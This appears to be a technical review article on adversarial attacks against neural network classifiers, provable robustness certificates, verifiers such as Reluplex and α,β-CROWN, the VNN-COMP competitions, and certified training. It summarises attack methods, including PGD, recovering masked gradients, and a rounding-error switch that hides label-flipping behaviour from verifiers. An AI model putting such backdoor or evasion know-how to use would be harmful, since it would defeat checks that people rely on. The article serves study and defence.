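# Provable Defences Against Adversarial Attacks: What Has Been Settled and What Is Proved Impossible

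## What does it take to settle an adversarial threat?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning system that makes the system err. In the best-known cases, someone alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a program that recognised a cat now reports a dog. Researchers have mathematically proven defences against some attacks, and theorems that rule out a whole class of defences against others. Both kinds of result hold only for an exactly described attack, so researchers must describe the attack before they can prove either.

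### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, so the photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 coordinates. A neural network computes a score for every class and returns the highest-scoring one. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie, and moving an input across it changes the label.

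Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this boundary lies close to ordinary images. For every network and every image they tried, a simple search found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. They named such images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some that had learned from different data.

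A classifier much simpler than a neural network shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 coordinates (numbers between 0 and 1) by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, sums the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A photograph scores +0.90. An attacker lowers every coordinate with a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises every coordinate with a negative weight by the same amount. (Assume every coordinate stays between 0 and 1.) Each change moves the total by only 0.0003, but all the changes move it in the same direction, so it falls by 0.96, to −0.06, and the output becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the total by about 0.017.

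Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that if the weights have average size m and each of n coordinates moves by ε, the weighted sum moves by ε·m·n, which grows with n even when ε stays fixed. When they applied this to a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. But measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed marked non-linearity even close to the original image, and more in adversarial directions than in random ones. The linear example therefore proves that many dimensions are enough to produce adversarial examples, but leaves open why deep networks have them.

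### Threat models

A threat model states precisely what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. It excludes cases where the classifier's answer should change, such as when the attacker replaces the cat with a photograph of a dog. It usually limits the attacker to a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a given distance of the original. Four ways of measuring distance are common, and the linear classifier above shows how much they differ.

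| Measure | What it limits | Change that brings the score of +0.90 to zero |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one coordinate | about 7.5/255 on every coordinate |
| ℓ2 | the ordinary length of the change (root of the sum of squares) | about 1.6 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the sizes of all changes | 90 |
| ℓ0 | the number of coordinates changed | at least 90 coordinates |

For images, the common ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 and 2/255. Image files record brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight or two steps, respectively. A guarantee weakens when it is converted from one measure to another. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, another common budget, contains the whole ℓ∞ ball only up to a radius of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. A proof for that ℓ2 ball therefore falls well short of the 8/255 budget.

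*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, takes as standard the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's full design and all its parameters. A proof about every point in the ball holds whatever the attacker knows.

### Why defences kept failing

For years researchers judged a defence by running known attacks against it. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. It then takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The network's accuracy under the strongest attacks tried is its empirical robust accuracy.

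*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradient that attacks use to find adversarial examples. Some passed the image through a processing step that had no usable derivative, others added randomness, and others chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient, for instance by computing it as if the processing step left the image unchanged, or by averaging it over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. Four of the seven, on their own, had 0% accuracy under attack.

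In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen further defences, although the defenders had by then tried attacks tailored to their own designs. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so no fixed set of tests could have exposed them. A defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

Adversarial training is the main defence to have withstood later attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to minimise its loss under the worst allowed change to each image. Formally, it minimises over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is the network's parameters, L is its loss (a measure of its error), x is an image, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over every δ in the set S of allowed changes. During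 training, PGD repeatedly searches for the worst δ for each image, and the network learns from the altered image with its correct label. The paper's CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy at 8/255, and the attacks of Athalye and colleagues left it at 47%. The method has improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 93.6% clean accuracy (accuracy on untouched images) and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. PGD can find a harmful δ but cannot rule out a worse one, so 75.28% is an upper estimate that a later attack may lower.

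The problem extends beyond small image collections. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD against publicly available image models. The altered pictures also misled commercial systems that answer questions about images, in 22% to 100% of attempts depending on the task and the system.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack inside the threat model changes the prediction. Li and colleagues express the task as a minimisation that finds, for each rival class, the smallest lead the true class's score has over the rival's anywhere in the ball. If that smallest lead is positive for every rival, no attack exists. Failed attacks cannot provide a certificate, however many are run, because each point they test gives only an upper bound on the minimum, and a proof needs a lower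 bound.

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never reports "proved" when an attack exists, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or an attack. For the linear classifier, a single multiplication is enough for sound and complete verification. A budget of ε can lower the score by at most 30.72·ε, so at 7/255 the score stays above 0.05 and the label is safe, while at 8/255 the attack described earlier succeeds. For deep networks, complete verification is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers instead compute a quick lower bound on the lead, and an input they fail to prove safe may still be safe. Some verifiers are probabilistic, with a small, stated chance of giving a false proof.

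Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, and empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one successful attack cannot refute a reported empirical robust accuracy of 75%, since that figure already allows for failures. In contrast, a certificate is refuted by a single counterexample inside its radius.

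A certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Any classifier that uses at least two labels has a decision boundary, and inputs right beside it cannot have a certificate of useful size. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) formalises this as an objection to inferring robustness everywhere from robustness at selected points.

### Four conditions for a settled threat

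A threat counts as settled when a defence meets four conditions. The first is that the proof must be sound, including in its software implementation. Many certificates assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) lists this gap among its limitations and closes it for most of its certificates by rechecking them with cautious rounding.

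The radius must be useful, at least large enough to cover changes that people would overlook.

To settle a threat, a defence must not lose too much accuracy or require too much computation. A classifier that always outputs "cat" is perfectly robust but useless. Even adversarial training, which doesn't prove robustness, lowers accuracy. Across the four benchmark settings that Bunzel compared, the clean accuracy of robust models was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of matching design.

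Finally, the threat model must match what attackers do, and the usual balls are weakest here. Rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign takes the input outside the small ℓ∞ ball. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges the complaint that such models are too weak, because real attackers need not stay in the ball, and also too strong, because attackers often can't control every pixel. The paper defends the balls as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. That seems right, since failing the minimum is informative, but passing it settles only the threat inside the ball.

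### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that users will read too much into certificates even when the mathematics is correct. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance from the input received to the nearest input with a different label. This shows that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct or that nobody has already tampered with the input. In their extreme example, a classifier ignores its input and always favours the same class with a fixed score of 0.75, so every input gets a useless certificate. In a more realistic case, an attacker may alter a picture of a cat so much that the verifier certifies it as "dog". Academic tests don't reveal this problem because the researchers know the true labels, which a deployed system lacks. Cullen and colleagues add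 that an attacker can use the certified radius to narrow the search for adversarial inputs, so only trusted people should see it. They most fear "security theater", where an organisation drops its other protections because it has been given a "guarantee".

Certificate researchers can grant most of this, since it follows from the definition, but they do have an answer on tampering. Suppose the attacker keeps to a budget ε and the system accepts an input only if its certified radius is at least ε. The untouched original then lies inside the certified ball, so the attack has not changed the label. If the label is wrong, the model would have mislabelled the original as well. Any certificate for a successful adversarial example must therefore have a radius smaller than the change the attacker made. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known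 to stay within the certified bound.

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three things people mean by a "certified defence": a training method, a score on a test set, and this check at the time of use, with refusal when it fails. The check rejects legitimate inputs near the boundary, and an attacker can provoke refusals on purpose. It also does not answer the strongest part of the objection, because the guarantee holds only if the attacker keeps to the budget, and no certificate can establish that the attacker will.

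### Three meanings of "impossible"

Negative results need the same care, since "no defence is possible" can mean three different things. One is that no robust classifier exists, however much time and data the defender has. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) lists several theorems of this kind for idealised data, such as points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions. These theorems don't show that photographs resemble such data, and the robustness of human eyesight is some evidence that they do not.

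It can also mean that a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can find it or run it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs such a task for a broad but restricted class of learning algorithms. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a later one that relies on cryptography. Inputs of one class begin with the bit 0, followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. Inputs of the other class begin with 1, followed by real coin flips. The first bit identifies the class perfectly, so the attacker overwrites it. A robust classifier must then tell the generator's output from coin flips, which is feasible with unlimited time or the generator's secret key, but infeasible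 for anyone who learns from examples alone.

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their strong sense of hard, the task would yield basic cryptographic tools. They would be very surprised if classifying pictures of cats and dogs yielded such tools, and they suggest that the right algorithm for natural tasks may not have been discovered yet. The NP-completeness of complete verification is a different computational barrier. It concerns checking an arbitrary network, and a defender can build one that is easier to check.

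The third and narrowest meaning is that one particular method cannot supply the proof. Many certificates rely on a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) shows that these certificates are weaker for networks built from linear pieces, as most are, so these networks need extra capacity just to make their robustness provable. It proposes building networks from smooth functions instead.

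## Can a trained network be checked exactly?

A perturbation ball holds far too many inputs to test one by one. For the most common kind of neural network, a verifier can instead divide the ball into a finite number of regions and solve an easy problem in each. The number of regions can be enormous, so whether exact checking is practical depends on how many the verifier can skip.

### Linear pieces

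A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs the sum; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. The whole network is therefore a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches between on and off.

Suppose a network has one input x, which the attacker may set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x − 1). The correct class leads its only rival by 1.5 + 3a − 4b. Neuron a switches on at x = 0 and neuron b at x = 0.5, so the lead has three linear pieces: 1.5 up to x = 0, then 1.5 + 3x up to x = 0.5, then 5.5 − 5x. Its lowest value is 0.5, at x = 1, so no attack succeeds.

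In a larger network, each on/off pattern covers a region bounded by flat surfaces. Finding the smallest lead in that region is a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear conditions), which computers solve quickly. But n neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Many of these never occur (in the small network, b cannot be on while a is off), but a verifier still has to rule them out.

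### Why checking is hard in the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Showing that the problem is in NP is the easy half of the proof, because running the network once on a proposed attack is enough to check it.

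The other half translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. An example is "(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r)". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark called SAT ReLU that encodes such formulas with a single hidden layer, using one neuron per clause and two per variable. An encoding of that size works as follows:

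1. The inputs p, q and r range from 0 (false) to 1 (true).
2. The neuron for the first clause is ReLU(1 − p − q − r). It outputs 1 if all three variables are 0, and 0 if at least one is 1. For the second clause, 1 − p and 1 − q replace p and q, which gives ReLU(p + q − r − 1).
3. The first output is 1 minus both clause neurons, so for true/false inputs it reaches 1 only if both clauses hold.
4. Fractions could cheat, since p = q = r = 0.5 also gives a first output of 1. The second output therefore adds up ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) and the same expression for q and r. Each expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

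An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Here p = 1, q = r = 0 is one. Writing down such a network takes little work even for a long formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT fast. (The original proof uses similar clause neurons. Its printed condition for keeping inputs near 0 or 1 also lets 0.5 through, a slip that the second output above repairs.)

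This rules out a complete verifier that is fast on all networks, unless every problem in NP is easy. It does not show that any particular trained network is hard to check. Even the networks from the proof can be checked at moderate size. SAT ReLU has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools answered all of them correctly, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

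### Branch and bound, by hand

Most top verifiers first compute a quick lower bound on the lead, and divide the problem into cases only if the bound is too low. The small network above illustrates each step.

The crudest bound tracks the range of every neuron separately. Neurons a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 1.5 + 0 − 4 = −2.5, which is too low to prove that the lead stays positive. The calculation combines a = 0 with b = 1, although b reaches 1 only at x = 1, where a is also 1.

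CROWN, a method from 2018, preserves this connection by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Neuron b has a negative weight in the lead, so the verifier needs an upper limit on it. The sum inside b runs from −3 to 1, and the line joining the ReLU's values at those ends gives b ≤ (x + 1)/2. Neuron a has a positive weight and needs a lower limit. The bound a ≥ αx is valid for any α between 0 and 1, and CROWN fixes α in advance, here at 1. The lead is then at least 1.5 + 3x − 2(x + 1) = x − 0.5, which is never below −1.5. In a deep network, CROWN substitutes such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of that function over an ℓ∞ ball is as easy to find as it was for the linear cat-or-dog classifier.

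The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes, which are the α in its name, by gradient ascent. In the example, the lead is at least (3α − 2)x − 0.5. Setting α = 2/3 removes the dependence on x and raises the bound to −0.5, which is still slightly too low for a proof.

The verifier now branches on neuron b. If b is off, the lead is 1.5 + 3a, which is at least 1.5. If b is on, the lead is 5.5 + 3a − 8x, and since a ≥ x, it is at least 5.5 − 5x, which never falls below 0.5. The lead is positive in both cases, so the input has a certificate.

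| Step | Limits used | Proven minimum lead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | a ≥ 0, b ≤ 1 | −2.5 |
| CROWN | a ≥ x, b ≤ (x + 1)/2 | −1.5 |
| Tuned slope | a ≥ 2x/3, b ≤ (x + 1)/2 | −0.5 |
| Branch with b off | a ≥ 0, b = 0 | 1.5 |
| Branch with b on | a ≥ x, b = 2x − 1 | 0.5 |

The β is used if the verifier branches on a instead. When a is on, the bound is x − 0.5 as before. Its minimum over the whole range is −1.5, at x = −1, but this case only covers x ≥ 0. Because x is not negative there, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound, so the result remains valid. With β = 1 the bound becomes −0.5 everywhere, which is better but still not a proof. Recomputing the range of b for x ≥ 0 improves it further. The sum inside b now runs from −1 to 1, the upper line drops to b ≤ x, and the lead is at least 1.5 − x, which has a minimum of 0.5 at x = 1. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025),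 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include the developers' account of adding this kind of tightening to α,β-CROWN, which cut running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

If a case remains unproved, the verifier divides it again. For a ReLU network this process must end, because eventually every neuron is fixed as active or inactive and each remaining case is a linear program. How long it takes depends on how many neurons can switch between the two states inside the ball and on which ones the verifier splits first.

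### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The first success on networks built for a real task came before these methods, with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its original design looked up each decision in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was hard to fit in certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

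Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex gives every neuron two variables, one for the weighted sum and one for the output, and at first allows their values to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into an "on" and an "off" case only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest.

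Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a defined region of inputs where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input on which one network's output differed from the original table. On eight simpler test problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight and the best general-purpose solver solved three.

These proofs were slow. Checking one property of a single network took 50 hours. Checking another took 110 hours for 41 networks and ran out of time on four more. The check of a third property, on one network, never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 problems made from the same ten properties, and Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved them all. One of these, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, since the 2026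 tools could use graphics processors, but tighter bounds also leave far fewer cases to examine.

### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must report a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. In 2026 the regular track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The networks had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters, and included image classifiers, aircraft controllers and predictors for power grids.

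α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2024 and 2025. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That percentage is somewhat flattering, because nearly a third of the problems came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, all of which α,β-CROWN solved. Without that benchmark its share is 91%.

Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it finished well ahead of verifiers that other groups had developed for years. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that its creators think may be new. It was one of five tools without a recorded wrong answer.

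The other eight tools gave 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955 of them, and its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The count combines dangerous false proofs with faulty counterexamples, which are only a nuisance. Still, established verifiers contain bugs, which matters to anyone who relies on a certificate.

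### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Two small vision transformers, which use the architecture behind current language models and have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, were much harder. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties, even though each pixel could change by just 1/255.

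This contrast is partly due to how the images were chosen. The transformer benchmark excluded images that a simple bound could certify, while the VGG16 benchmark had no such filter. The architecture also matters, because transformers multiply computed quantities with each other and apply softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Neither operation consists of linear pieces, so fixing on/off patterns no longer makes the problem exact, and a verifier has to split the ranges into ever smaller parts.

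How hard a ReLU network is to check depends more on how many neurons can switch inside the ball than on how many parameters it has. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network without changing its function so that more neurons can switch, and the same property becomes harder to prove. The number of inputs also matters. Several tools solved every problem in a family of networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Even for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 problems open, although the organisers had deliberately included many hard ones.

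A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, far more than the winner, but this result should be treated with caution. The benchmark's creators had removed most images with known attacks, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, note that another verifier, Marabou, was earlier unsound on the same task because the commercial optimiser it relied on could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

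### Proofs about real numbers, networks made of rounded ones

Even a verifier without bugs usually analyses an idealised network that uses exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. This mismatch creates two separate problems.

The verifier itself may make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit such errors. They searched efficiently for inputs that refuted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

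Even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic, the deployed network is a different function from the idealised one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain this with sums such as 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. In the common double-precision format, with rounding downwards, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, so the same network can produce different outputs for the same input.

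A malicious designer can use rounding errors to hide a switch in a network. The network computes a sum whose result depends on the order or precision of the calculation, and that result determines whether the network behaves normally or flips its labels. The network is harmless in exact arithmetic, so a verifier certifies it, and the flaw appears only on the machine the designer targeted. Szász and colleagues built such networks and fooled every verifier they tested.

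This attack requires the attacker to control the network and know where it will run. In an honestly trained network, rounding differences are usually tiny and should matter mainly where the lead is close to zero, so a proof with some margin is much safer than one without. A fully rigorous verifier, though, must cover every order of operations the machine might use, which Szász and colleagues argue is considerably harder to compute. They point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as an alternative.

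The competition has faced the same issue. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the property's conditions by a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the ball, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output meets its condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since a borderline case may still give a different result on another machine.

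### Proofs that others can check

An outsider can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier outputs only "proved", the user has to trust many thousands of lines of code.

Proof-producing verifiers address this by writing out a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the small network, the proof would list the two cases for neuron b and, for each, the inequalities that show the lead stays positive. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, however the verifier chose its slopes and branches. Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. The competition still doesn't require them, but its organisers want to require them in the long term. Such a proof protects against bugs and rounding in the verifier. It covers the deployed network only if the inequalities also allow for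 that network's rounding.

### From one input to all inputs

A certificate for one input is a local guarantee that no small change to that input alters the network's prediction, while a global guarantee would establish this for every input.

Verifiers can cover the entire input space if a network has few inputs and the property concerns one input at a time. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 12 problems in a benchmark with two to six inputs per problem, which tests safety conditions that must hold in every state of a control system. Global robustness is harder to check because it compares pairs of inputs. Katz and colleagues expressed it by placing two copies of the network side by side, feeding them inputs that differ by at most δ, and requiring that their outputs differ by at most ε. This doubles the number of neurons, and the search is no longer restricted to a small region.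 They succeeded only on small networks.

If a robustness property requires nearby inputs to get the same label, instead of similar scores, every useful classifier fails it at the decision boundary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the requirement to confident predictions. If two inputs are close and the network is highly confident about both, it must give them the same label. A system could send the less confident cases to a person.

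Their tool, TwoSafe, passes both inputs through the network in parallel and keeps a separate bound on the difference between them at every layer. These bounds are much tighter than those found by bounding each copy alone and subtracting, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The main soundness results have computer-checked proofs. Earlier tools for this property handled up to 15 ReLU neurons, while TwoSafe handled networks with 500, including one with 561 inputs that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. By comparison, tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, and the image classifiers in the competition have thousands of inputs.

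## Can a network be trained so that it is easy to prove robust?

The verifiers described so far check networks that have already been trained, and some of these networks are too hard for them to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks at 8/255. It kept 41.62% accuracy under the standard set of four attacks, but a complete verifier with up to ten minutes per image could not certify any of the first 500 test images. De Palma then trained a second network with the same architecture to be easy to verify, and the verifier certified 35.8% of those images. The second network's clean accuracy was 55.13%, compared with 78.16% for the first.

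Certified training puts a simple verifier inside the training loop, so that gradient descent adjusts the weights both to give the right labels and to make robustness provable with little computation.

### Interval bound propagation

Training processes every image many times, so the bound has to be very fast to compute. Most current methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), the previous section's calculation with separate ranges. IBP describes the possible values of each neuron by a centre and a radius. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, the new centre is W times the old centre plus b, and the new radius is |W| times the old radius, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. IBP then applies ReLU to the two ends of each interval.

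Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The second layer computes the correct class's lead, p − q − 0.1.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
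| p | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| q | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Lead | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The network is robust, but IBP cannot prove it. IBP's lowest value for the lead combines p = 0.6, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with q = 0.6, which requires x₁ = 0.7. After the first layer, IBP keeps only the two intervals and loses the fact that both depend on the same x₁. In the actual lead, x₁ cancels out, leaving 2x₂ − 0.1. A network that computed 2x₂ − 0.1 directly would give the same answers in this region, and IBP would find its exact range.

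Ordinary networks are full of such cancellations, and the looseness they cause in the bound compounds with depth. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs with random weights of +0.1 or −0.1. The values stay about the same size from layer to layer because the terms largely cancel, but the interval's radius grows tenfold in each layer, or about fivefold where ReLU cuts off the negative half. After seven layers the radius is more than 100,000 times its size at the input, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

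### Training on the bound

Adversarial training minimizes PGD's estimate of the worst loss in the ball, which may be too low. Certified training instead minimizes IBP's upper bound on that loss. The bound may be too high, but the true worst loss can't exceed it.

For each training image, the method computes IBP's lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival class and uses these bounds in the loss in place of the actual leads. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)). In the example, IBP's bound of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.74, while the true worst lead of 0.1 gives 0.64. Gradient descent reduces this loss both by raising the lead and by narrowing the interval.

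Starting with the full radius makes training unstable. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how the first version of IBP training raised the radius gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the data. Later versions shortened this phase by using smaller starting intervals and penalising wide ones.

The resulting networks are easy to verify but not very accurate. Kaulen and colleagues extensively retuned IBP training and reached 69.18% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. De Palma's attack-trained network for the same radius had 88.23% clean accuracy, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the images tested.

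### Why a looser bound can train better

Training with a tighter bound often does not produce a better network, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst loss. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) notes that IBP can outperform training with more complicated relaxations, and De Palma attributes the success of the loosest relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

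CROWN, the method from the previous section that encloses each neuron between straight lines, can produce bounds that jump when the weights barely change. It usually gives a neuron's lower line a slope of 1 if the neuron's range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. If the range is −1.01 to 1, the slope is 0 and the line never falls below 0. If a small change in the weights makes the range −0.99 to 1, the slope becomes 1 and the line falls to −0.99. The gradient doesn't capture this jump because it measures only gradual change. IBP puts the neuron's output between 0 and 1 in both cases.

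The final certificate also doesn't have to use the training bound. After training, a complete verifier can use tight bounds and branch and bound, so the training bound only has to guide training well. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) found that approximating the branch-and-bound loss more closely does not necessarily train a better network.

Tighter relaxations may still have unused potential. De Palma cites theoretical work, including a 2024 paper by Baader and others, in which networks trained with them have greater representational power. De Palma also cites attempts to overcome the optimisation problem by smoothing the loss.

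### Blending attacks and bounds

The best current methods for ReLU networks combine the two estimates of the worst loss. MTL-IBP, one of the methods that *Expressive Losses* tested, minimises

α × (loss from the IBP bound) + (1 − α) × (loss at the point that PGD finds).

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP training. In the two-input example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

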